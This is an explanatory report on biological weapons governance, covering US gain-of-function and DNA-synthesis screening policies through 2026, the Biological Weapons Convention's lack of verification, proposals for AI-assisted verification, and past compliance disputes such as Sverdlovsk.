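A purpose test permits reckless work as long as its aim is peaceful, and a list of pathogens misses any that were left off. A functional rule can cover both cases because it depends on neither the organism nor the scientist's motive. For example, the cowpox work at Saint Louis University had a protective aim, so its legality under the BWC was open to argument. A rule against making human pathogens more virulent would have covered it regardless of motive.

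The United States has been developing such rules for more than twenty years, mostly as conditions on research grants and not as criminal law.

### Seven experiments of concern

In 2001 Australian scientists who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. Partly in response, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, set up a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to consider which experiments deserve review before they start. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, named seven "experiments of concern". These were experiments that would:

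1. make a vaccine ineffective
2. make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
4. make a pathogen spread more easily
5. change which species a pathogen infects
6. help an agent escape diagnosis or detection
7. help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon

The committee wanted experts to review such experiments, and did not propose banning them.

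The government adopted a version of these categories in 2012, after research groups led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. The 2012 policy applied only if a project involved one of fifteen listed agents and was likely to have one of seven effects. The SARS virus was not on the list, so the policy did not cover a project to make SARS more transmissible. Officials added separate guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017.

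The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these rules and divided risky research into two categories. Category 1 combined a list with a functional test. The research had to involve a listed agent and be likely to produce at least one of nine outcomes, and the institution or funding agency had to judge that someone could misuse the results with little or no modification. The list was much longer than in 2012 and included every select agent and most other pathogens that require high-containment laboratories.

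Category 2 covered work on any pathogen, without depending on a list, if the pathogen could probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease. It also covered work that would probably turn another pathogen into one of these. Outcomes that triggered review included greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in humans. A scientist who started with an obscure animal virus could therefore need approval because the experiment might make it dangerous to people.

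### A definition without a list

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff interpreted the policy, say it was introduced and then quickly rescinded.

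The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), targets "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Under the order, it is dangerous if it could have significant consequences for society and if it seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to spread. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson traces most of these outcomes to the 2004 report. They are even closer to the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The order differs from that policy mainly in having no list of agents.

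One of the seven outcomes, re-creating "an eradicated or extinct agent," is not really a function, because a rule against it still depends on which organism a scientist is making.

The order gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines such research slightly more broadly than the order does, adding work that has "a substantial risk" of achieving one of the outcomes. Work that "could potentially" produce one may receive funding only after an independent federal body has reviewed it.

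| Document | Agents covered | Outcomes listed | Required link to an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | Fifteen named agents | Seven | The research produces it, aims at it or can be reasonably anticipated to produce it |
| 2024 policy, Category 1 | A much longer list | Nine | The research produces it or can be reasonably anticipated to do so |
| 2024 policy, Category 2 | Any pathogen with pandemic potential, or likely to gain it | Four | As in Category 1 |
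| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin | Seven | The research seeks or achieves it |
| 2026 policy, prohibited research | Any biological agent or toxin | Seven | The research seeks it, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it |

A footnote to the 2026 policy adds the creation of mirror organisms to the prohibited outcomes. Article I of the BWC might not stop a laboratory from making a mirror cell out of curiosity, so the functional rule prevents something a purpose test could allow. But the footnote names a kind of organism, which makes it a small list. The policy also uses lists to bar funding for life sciences work in certain countries or with certain institutions and individuals abroad.

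The policy is not yet fully in operation. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) lists deadlines of 18 October 2026 for setting up the federal review body, 17 November for agencies' guidance, and 16 January 2027 for universities and other funded institutions to set up their own review committees. The funding suspension that Trump ordered in 2025 continues until the guidance and the federal reviews are in place.

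Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Federally funded institutions must also report dangerous projects that private donors pay for. The policy only encourages laboratories with no federal funding to adopt similar reviews, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping all such research would require further legislation.

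Scientists disagree about whether the policy will make people safer. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the policy could hinder outbreak response, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) have similar concerns about limiting research that is already carefully regulated. Wain-Hobson supports the ban. He also likes the case-by-case review of uncertain projects, because no set of lists could cover everything biologists might do.

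Dropping the list creates problems even for people who support the policy's aims. Changing the host range of a virus is one of the seven outcomes, but researchers routinely adapt human viruses to mice to test vaccines. A list of dangerous agents would exclude much of this work automatically. Under the new policy, it is excluded only by a judgement that it could not have "significant negative societal consequences". Institutions also have to check all their life sciences research, including work on harmless microbes.

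### Screening DNA orders

Rules on synthetic DNA have also been moving from naming organisms towards describing what sequences do. Scientists can order a piece of DNA by sending its sequence to a supplier. Before making the DNA, the supplier uses software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, staff can check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. The supplier is using a list to decide which orders need attention, and something like a purpose test to decide whether to fill them.

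Matching sequences against a database produces false alarms, because dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. It can also miss a harmful sequence that resembles nothing in the database.

In the United States, screening began as voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* traces it from government guidance in 2010 to a funding requirement under President Biden's executive order on AI. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, explains in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. At first, suppliers would look mainly for sequences from regulated agents. From 13 October 2026, they were also to look for other sequences "known to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity", according to the Johns Hopkins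 Center for Health Security.

Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, described this as a shift "from resemblance to function". Ram also noted, eleven days before the deadline, that the government had not issued its promised guidance. The framework's future was also uncertain, because Trump's order of May 2025 had given officials 90 days to revise or replace it.

The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, as well as benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight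 years. New benchtop machines must generally refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised. The government will phase in the rules, which take full effect in October 2027.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of "sequences of concern" and the algorithm for identifying them. NIST will therefore largely decide how far American screening depends on function. It will also test suppliers and their software, which is better than letting companies certify themselves.

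The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*, quotes biosecurity specialists who raised other concerns. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers are encouraged but not required to replace or buy back. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work.

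Congress could extend the rules to everyone. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen their orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine Cotton's bill with a similar House bill. NTI's argument about competition is persuasive, because under a rule tied to research grants, a supplier with only private customers can save money by not screening.

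Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would place binding duties on companies that sell synthetic DNA in the European Union, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve it before it becomes law.

American rules may affect foreign suppliers before European rules do. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that requirements for access to the US market could spread screening through economic incentives, without a multilateral agreement. That seems plausible for large companies that want American customers, but these requirements give a supplier that sells only in its home market no reason to start screening.

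### How much can a sequence reveal?

Screening by function would be simple if software could reliably predict what a sequence does. In 2010 a National Academies committee concluded that regulators could not use such predictions to define select agents, then or in the foreseeable future. Whether a microbe causes disease depends on how its genes work together and on the host it infects, and biologists could not predict this from a genome with the certainty that a regulation needs.

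The committee saw a more modest use for sequences. Regulators could use them to decide whether a new or altered organism belongs to a listed species, and could flag other worrying sequences without treating them as select agents.

Prediction has improved a great deal since 2010. AI systems such as AlphaFold can predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences, and a protein's shape often gives clues about what it does. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs worked but most did not, so even for a very small virus the models could not reliably predict which genomes would function. Predicting whether an altered virus would spread between people is much harder, because that also depends on human bodies and behaviour.

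AI has also made matching less reliable. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that DNA screening software had missed some AI-redesigned proteins. The software's developers then largely fixed the problem.

The 2010 finding is therefore still a good reason not to base a ban on predictions about whole organisms, but it is a weaker objection to screening DNA orders. A supplier can check whether biologists already know that a sequence contributes to disease, which requires a good record of past experiments but no prediction. In practice, the supplier would be checking orders against another list, organised by what sequences do instead of which species they come from. The list would still go out of date, though one entry might cover the same harmful gene in many organisms.

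### Can scientists know the outcome in advance?

Scientists may not know an experiment's outcome until they have done it. A rule that applied only after a dangerous result would come too late, and a rule that applied whenever such a result was conceivable would cover much of biology.

American officials have tried to solve this with a standard of reasonable expectation. Under the 2024 policy, an outcome was "reasonably anticipated" if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". These experts did not have to be confident that the outcome would happen, but it did not count if it was technically possible but highly unlikely. The U.S. Government used almost the same words in 2026 to define research that "has the potential" for an outcome.

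This standard does not depend on the scientist's beliefs. A researcher who never considered that a virus might become more virulent could still need a review if other virologists would have expected it. That makes the standard easier to apply than a test of intent and gives scientists a reason to consult colleagues before they start.

The mousepox experiment is a hard case for this standard. The Australian team did not expect such a lethal virus, but the virologists Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued in 2001 that others could have predicted it from earlier research. If experts can disagree about this even after seeing the result, a review committee could easily have approved the experiment beforehand. But by the time scientists at Saint Louis University repeated the work in 2003, the result had been published. The standard would have caught the repeat, and probably the cowpox experiment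 that followed. It works better for experiments that resemble earlier ones than for those with surprising results.

The phrase "non-trivial likelihood" also leaves a lot to judgement. One reviewer might consider a 1 per cent chance trivial while another does not. The threshold ought to depend on how serious the harm could be, since a 1 per cent chance of creating a pandemic virus is worse than a 50 per cent chance of creating a slightly hardier plant fungus. The policies require reviewers to consider severity, but as a separate condition, so the definition doesn't lower the probability needed to trigger a review when the possible harm is more serious. AI developers who set capability thresholds have a similar problem when they must judge a model's abilities before training it.

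The 2026 policy makes the judgement harder by attaching different consequences to different degrees of risk. A project that poses a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome is ineligible for funding, while one that "could potentially" produce that outcome may go ahead after review. The policy does not define "substantial risk". Baer expects institutions to struggle with the distinction, whereas the official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls the policy a "single, clear standard". Baer's view is more convincing. Reasonable expectation works well enough for deciding which projects need a closer look, because a mistake usually causes only a few months of delay. It works less well for a ban, because two careful committees could disagree about the same project.

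Scientists also have an incentive to understate the risk. The lead researcher has to state in writing whether a project falls under the policy, and the federal review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. An institution can lose its funding over a deliberately false answer. Audits should catch some dishonest applications, but they will be less effective when a researcher is sincerely optimistic about the risk.

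If a project unexpectedly meets the policy's definition of dangerous research, the lead researcher must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. By then the organism may already exist, so this rule cannot prevent an accidental discovery like the Australian one, but it can stop the researchers from continuing or repeating the work.

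## Why does the convention have no inspectors?

An American funding agency can audit a laboratory's answers and stop its grant, but no international body has comparable powers over a party to the BWC. The treaty has no verification system, meaning procedures for other states or an international organisation to check that a party is complying. During the negotiations, Britain thought such checks were technically impossible, and the United States thought the weapons had too little military value for cheating to matter much. Governments later spent more than six years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The parties have not negotiated over an inspection system since.

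### Why the negotiators left it out

The British working paper of August 1968 argued that verification, as disarmament negotiators normally understood it, was not possible for biological weapons. The organisms had medical and veterinary uses, and a government could grow them quickly and cheaply in an ordinary or improvised laboratory. British officials thought that a ban some states might evade was better than no ban.

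The British draft of 1969 would have let a state that believed an enemy had attacked it with biological weapons complain to the UN Secretary-General, whom the Security Council would have authorised in advance to investigate. The Soviet-bloc draft instead sent every complaint to the Security Council. Article VI of the treaty does the same, so any of the Council's five permanent members can block an investigation.

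Nixon's advisers doubted that germs were much use in battle, because they take days to make people ill and their effects depend on the weather. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It had already given up its biological weapons regardless of what other states did, so it gave up little by accepting a treaty without inspectors, and the treaty might discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon. The Soviet Union was unwilling to admit foreign inspectors, so insisting on them would probably have meant no treaty.

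The British argument has held up better than the American one. Biological weapons are still hard to inspect for, but the claim that they had little military value was doubtful even in 1969. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some biological capability, and American trials at sea had suggested that a cloud of germs could cover a very large area. The Soviet leadership evidently saw some value in the weapons too, because it expanded its secret programme after signing the treaty.

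### Twenty-one ways to check

The end of the Cold War made governments more willing to accept inspectors, and negotiators were already including inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1991 the BWC's parties set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. It met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures. For each, the experts considered whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would expose commercial secrets.

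| Type of measure | Measures assessed | What they might reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Monitoring publications, monitoring laws, data on transfers and production, sharing information between states, exchange visits | Unusual purchases, or scientists who suddenly stop publishing | Most oddities have innocent explanations |
| Declarations | Reports by each state on its own sites | What a site claims to do | A cheat can lie or leave a site out |
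| Remote sensing | Satellites, aircraft, ground-based surveillance | Large plants and outdoor test ranges | Cannot see what happens indoors |
| Inspection from outside a site | Sampling, observation, auditing | Organisms that have escaped, or deliveries that do not match the stated work | Gives only indirect evidence |
| Inspection inside a site | Exchange visits, interviews, visual inspection, identifying key equipment, auditing, sampling, medical examinations | Filling machinery, false records, undeclared organisms | The host may clean up first or restrict access |
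| Continuous monitoring | Instruments, resident staff | Changes in what a plant makes | Expensive and intrusive |

The experts did not think any single measure was enough, but they saw more promise in combining measures. For example, a plant could declare what it makes, and inspectors could then audit its purchases and sales to check the declaration.

Their September 1993 report concluded that some of the measures would help strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), one of Richard Guthrie's reports from the BWC's meetings, points out that the parties have not examined the science of verification thoroughly since then. That is a serious gap, because cheap genetic sequencing now lets a laboratory learn far more from a small sample than it could in 1993.

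### The protocol and the American rejection

The parties responded to the report by creating the Ad Hoc Group, whose talks on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. In spring 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a compromise text of about 200 pages. Its system had three main parts:

- **Declarations.** States would report their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites.
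- **Visits.** Inspectors would make short visits to declared sites, some of them chosen at random, to encourage accurate reporting.
- **Investigations.** A state that suspected a breach could ask for an investigation of a facility, or of a place where someone seemed to have used a biological weapon.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the text and that redrafting would not make it acceptable. He gave three main reasons. The protocol would do little to expose or deter a violator, since a state with a secret programme could leave it out of its declarations. Visits could reveal trade secrets and weaknesses in American biodefence. The protocol might also weaken export controls, because some countries wanted to use it against the Australia Group.

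The protocol's supporters replied that it would have made cheating harder, even though it was never meant to guarantee detection. It would also have given states a way to follow up suspicions that they otherwise had to take to the Security Council. Even a visit that finds nothing has some use. According to CBW Events, one argument for routine visits is that governments have less reason to keep accurate records and enforce their own rules if nobody will ever check.

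Supporters also thought the risk to secrets was manageable. The draft let a host cover equipment and withhold unrelated documents, and inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention had been visiting chemical companies since 1997. Supporters thought it unfair for the United States to reject the draft as too weak when American negotiators had pushed for weaker visits, partly because the country's drug companies disliked the visits.

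The two main American objections were that inspectors would miss violations and that they would learn secrets. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other, because inspectors who see more of a site are more likely to find a violation but also more likely to learn secrets. The protocol could still have failed in both ways, if visits were too limited to catch anyone but intrusive enough to worry companies. It was indeed only modestly able to catch a well-hidden programme. But the United States offered no stronger inspection system in its place, so the choice in 2001 was between modest checks and none.

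The rejection looked worse six weeks later, when the *New York Times* disclosed the secret American biodefence projects. Critics suspected that the government had wanted to avoid declaring such work. That may have been part of the motive, but the administration's public reasons would have led it to the same decision.

Agreement would not have been certain even with American support, because Iran and several other states had their own objections to the text. The group worked by consensus, so one refusal was enough to stop it. CBW Events notes that some delegates wanted to continue without the United States and could have done so under a different voting rule. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the Review Conference then adjourned for a year.

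### Could inspectors find a weapons programme?

The technical case against verification goes roughly like this:

1. A weapons programme can fit into a small building and use the same equipment as a vaccine plant.
2. A government can destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it afterwards.
3. The work is illegal because of its purpose, and purpose leaves no physical trace.
4. Inspectors therefore cannot verify that a state is complying.

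Research and the production of modest amounts of an agent can fit in a small building. A programme that could supply an army is harder to fit in one, because it also needs to dry or stabilise the agent and to fill, test and store munitions. Some of the equipment for these steps has few peaceful uses. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of finding a large military programme than a small one meant for assassination or sabotage.

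Nuclear and chemical inspectors can measure how much material enters and leaves a facility, then ask about any difference. CBW Events explains that such balances are hard to draw up for biological materials because living organisms reproduce and die. A missing gram of bacteria means little when someone can grow a kilogram from it. But inspectors can still measure supplies that do not reproduce, such as the nutrients used to grow microbes.

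The premise about purpose is the most important one for the BWC, because under the general purpose criterion, whether work is legal depends on its purpose. A sample can show which organism is in a tank but not why it is there. Orders, budgets, test results and staff memories usually contain evidence of purpose. This evidence is weakest for defensive research, where the records of real defensive projects and disguised weapons projects may look much the same.

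The conclusion follows only if verification means certainty. Arms control inspectors rarely achieve certainty, and even a moderate chance of exposure may deter a government. CBW Events describes the question of how much verification is enough as one of policy. More money does not answer it, because confidence in the results does not rise in proportion to spending on inspections.

Several governments ran trials to see what inspectors could learn. In the early 1990s Canada and the Netherlands held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held practice inspections at its own sites, including a pharmaceutical pilot plant. Britain and Brazil later held a joint practice visit. The teams generally found that they could understand what a plant was doing from its records, a tour and interviews with staff, and that the hosts could protect their trade secrets.

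These trials are good evidence against the claim that visits would ruin companies. They are much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a cheat, because the hosts were cooperating and had no weapons programme to hide. In a better test, some hosts would have tried to conceal a mock programme. At the August 2025 meeting, some delegations suggested holding practice visits again.

The UN inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War tested whether inspectors could uncover a biological weapons programme that a government was hiding. The inspectors visited its main production plant early on, but Iraq said the plant made animal feed. They made progress by tracing imports through foreign suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Its hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that. Iraqi officials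 said much of it had gone to the provinces and disappeared in riots. In July 1995 they admitted to producing biological agents in bulk, but they didn't admit to putting them in weapons until the following month, after a senior official defected.

Iraq therefore counts against the strong version of the technical argument, because inspectors exposed a cover story by comparing quantities with the stated purpose. But they needed four years, and they had powers that no state would accept in an ordinary treaty. The Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country and backed them with sanctions.

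The same inspections also showed how hard it is to prove that a weapon no longer exists. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological stocks in 1991, but it had kept too few records for inspectors to confirm this. In early 2003 they still could not account for some of the anthrax, and the American and British governments treated the gap as a sign that Iraq had kept it. Investigators found no stocks after the invasion. An inspection system would need to keep governments from repeating this mistake, perhaps by stating that unaccounted-for material is a reason for more questions and does not prove a breach.

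### Yearly reports and a very small office

The parties do exchange some information. In 1986 they agreed on confidence-building measures, which are yearly reports on high-containment laboratories, outbreaks, vaccine plants, relevant laws, biodefence programmes and past weapons work. They last revised the reporting forms in 2011.

The parties submitted 106 reports in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 117 by 9 December 2025, the sixth record year in a row, according to CBW Events. That is still only about 62 per cent of the 189 parties. A missing report isn't much of a warning sign, because small governments often lack the staff to write one. Bhutan told the August 2025 meeting that a lack of resources, more than of political will, was the main obstacle. Japan has promoted a gradual approach in which a state starts with the forms it can complete and adds the others later.

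Nobody inspects sites to check states' reports, and each state chooses whether to publish its own. Delegates disagree about whether states have to submit them. Several want to make the reports mandatory, which would help only if someone could follow up on false ones. Asking for more detail might make the reports more informative but could result in fewer reports. There was broad agreement in 2025 that the reports can build trust but are not detailed enough to show whether a state is complying.

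The Implementation Support Unit collects the reports, organises meetings and helps governments that ask for advice, but it has no authority to investigate anyone. It started with three staff after the 2006 Review Conference, and the 2022 conference added a fourth post. By comparison, the OPCW has around 500 staff. The BWC's annual budget is about US$2 million, based on CBW Events' estimate that US$600,000 is roughly 30 per cent of it.

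The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, under a mechanism separate from the BWC. The mechanism does not cover a state suspected only of making or storing them.

### The Working Group

The 2022 Review Conference returned verification to the agenda by creating a Working Group on strengthening the treaty. Its seven topics are:

1. international cooperation and assistance
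2. developments in science and technology
3. confidence-building and transparency
4. compliance and verification
5. national implementation
6. help for states exposed to danger by a violation
7. the BWC's organisation and finances

The conference also asked for recommendations on two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to support cooperation under Article X.

Even if the group succeeds, it will not create inspectors. Its draft proposes another working group, open to all parties, to discuss compliance and verification for 20 days a year after the 2027 Review Conference. The support unit estimated the cost at about US$600,000 a year. Negotiations over an inspection system would probably come after that. Participants in the December 2025 session said a new BWC organisation would be at least a decade away even if talks on a legal agreement started immediately.

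The delegates have disagreed over what a verification system should cover. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States wanted to limit the discussion to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many others objected. Some pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions, such as Article III's ban on transfers. Others wanted to include Article X, which could make refusing an export licence a compliance issue.

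Delegations have also argued about whether every measure must be legally binding. Some say that no verification system works without legal force. Others accept a legally binding core but think voluntary measures could add to it. The second view seems more practical, as long as the voluntary measures do not replace the core. A state with something to hide can decline a voluntary visit without breaking any rule.

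Delegations also disagree about consensus, which a few want to require for every later decision. Russia and Iran have each used the consensus rule to block or weaken earlier agreements. In December 2024, for example, Russia stopped a plan for a special conference that would have created the two new bodies. Requiring consensus has one advantage for verification, because a major power might never admit inspectors under a system adopted over its objections. But a government with a secret programme could also help block the inspections that might expose it.

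The group missed its target of finishing in 2025. By the end of its December session that year, delegates had read only about two-thirds of a 29-page draft. They moved faster in 2026, and about 75 per cent of the text had at least informal agreement by the end of the February session. After the August session the figure was 93.5 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The progress included most of the section on what the verification talks would cover, after a Dutch facilitator proposed a compromise based on the wording of Article I.

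That percentage makes the group look closer to success than it may be. Delegates have accepted each paragraph on the assumption that they will later agree on the whole report, so if the report fails, none of them has to stand by the parts. The chairman had also set aside some of the hardest subjects, including consensus and economic sanctions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export controls as still deeply contested.

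The group's last five negotiating days before the 2027 Review Conference are scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said he was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might work better, and Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. That might help with investigating attacks, but the Protocol bans only use, so it offers little basis for inspecting a laboratory.

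In 2025, Guthrie cited estimates that the first set of new measures would cost two to three times the BWC's current budget. That would be a small sum for 189 countries, but many governments resist paying more to international bodies.

### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the BWC. The offer was surprising because the United States had opposed verification talks for more than two decades. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* points out that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

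AI could probably help with several of the measures that VEREX assessed, especially those that do not require entering a site. A system could translate the yearly reports, compare them with earlier ones and flag a laboratory that had disappeared from the list. It could also search scientific papers, patents, trade records and satellite images for signs of undeclared work. In Iraq, inspectors had to piece together purchases of growth medium from many suppliers. Software might detect a similar mismatch sooner if exporting countries shared their records.

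An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that AI could also help governments draft declarations, which would be useful to states with few staff. It presents off-site analysis as a way around governments' reluctance to let outsiders into dual-use laboratories. But it insists that AI should support human judgement, not decide whether a state is complying.

That limit is sensible, because software can infer a laboratory's purpose only from the data it receives. If a government keeps a project out of its reports, publications and purchase records, the system may have nothing to find. Even when the data show a military laboratory growing a dangerous organism, someone still has to find out why. An AI system would also have few examples to learn from, since investigators have documented only a handful of state biological weapons programmes, most of them decades old.

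False alarms would be another problem. Suppose a system screens 10,000 laboratories, 10 of which are doing banned work. If it flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will list about 109 laboratories, of which only 9 are doing banned work. The list could still be useful to an inspectorate, which would have about 109 sites to examine instead of 10,000. But the BWC has no inspectors to visit them, whereas the OPCW can send inspectors to the plants its algorithm selects.

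CBW Events also warns that classified information might leak if governments used it to train a shared system, and that states might refuse to trust conclusions nobody can explain. The lack of explanation is less of a problem if the system only points analysts to documents they can read for themselves. Ownership may be a harder problem, since Russia or China would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on the output of a model that an American agency had built.

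Some specialists welcomed the renewed attention anyway. In her *Statement on Biological Weapons* (2025), which a colleague read to a General Assembly committee that October, Filippa Lentzos saw an opportunity to modernise the treaty, provided that governments did so in a way that built confidence and cooperation. That November, China repeated that it wanted a legally binding protocol with effective verification.

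The United States held an event on the proposal in Geneva on 15 December 2025, where Thomas DiNanno, its under secretary of state for arms control, spoke. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), claimed only that AI and other technologies had "the potential to contribute" to verification, and listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. CBW Events judged that many aspects remained unresolved but took DiNanno's attendance as a sign of high-level interest.

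Little detail seems to have followed. When the August 2026 session opened, its only working paper came from Iran and concerned attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. On the first day, the American delegation raised questions about describing verification measures as "legally-binding". Without a legal duty to supply accurate data, an AI system would depend on what each government chose to share, and a state with a weapons programme would have the strongest reason to withhold useful data.

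## What happened when states were accused of breaking the ban?

A government that suspects another of breaking the BWC cannot send inspectors. It can ask for a meeting of the parties under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. If it thinks someone has used a biological weapon, it can also ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. Governments have rarely done any of these things. The largest known violation, the Soviet programme, came to light mainly through an accident and two defectors.

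### Who decides whether to investigate?

| Route | What it covers | Who can start it | Who decides | Can a veto stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation (Article V) | Any problem in applying the treaty | Any party | The parties at the meeting, by consensus | There is no formal veto, but the accused state can refuse to join a consensus |
| Complaint to the Security Council (Article VI) | A suspected breach | Any party | The Council, with at least nine of its 15 votes | Yes, from any of the five permanent members |
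| Secretary-General's mechanism | Alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons | Any UN member | The Secretary-General | No |

Article V only requires the parties to consult and cooperate, so Review Conferences in 1986 and 1991 worked out a procedure. A state normally begins by raising its concern privately with the accused government. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it can ask one of the treaty's three depositaries (Britain, Russia and the United States, which keep the official texts) to call a formal consultative meeting within about two months. Both sides present their case, and other parties can question them and bring technical experts. The meeting can suggest further steps but cannot order any state to open a laboratory for inspection.

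If the Security Council votes for an investigation under Article VI, every party must cooperate, but the treaty does not specify who would investigate or what should happen to a state that has broken the ban.

The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of chemical and biological weapons through a mechanism that the General Assembly established in 1987 and the Security Council reaffirmed in 1988, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. The Secretary-General can send a team without a vote, but has to borrow experts nominated by governments, and the team needs the host country's permission to enter. The Frankfurt peace research institute PRIF (2026) calls this the only international mechanism available for independently investigating alleged biological attacks. It has rarely been used for biological cases.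 UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations* lists inquiries in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013, all into chemical weapons.

In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying fungal toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. UN experts investigated by interviewing refugees in neighbouring countries, but they could not enter the areas where the attacks had allegedly happened and reached no firm conclusion. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later found that samples of the yellow material consisted largely of pollen and argued that it was bee droppings, but the American government never withdrew the accusation.

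### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's depositaries, yet it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Together with the army's own laboratories, the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height in the 1980s, as many as 60,000 by some estimates. Ken Alibek once directed a Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. He later said it could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run of less than a year, which is more capacity than any vaccine programme would need.

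On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. In March 1980, during the parties' first Review Conference, the United States asked the Soviet government for an explanation, and it again blamed contaminated meat.

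The story was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people do catch it from meat. When Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988, several American scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible. But two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had kept tissue samples, which showed that victims had breathed in the spores. In 1992 and 1993 Meselson led a team that interviewed survivors and relatives and mapped where the victims had been. The team found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on 2 April, and that animals had died in villages further along the same line.

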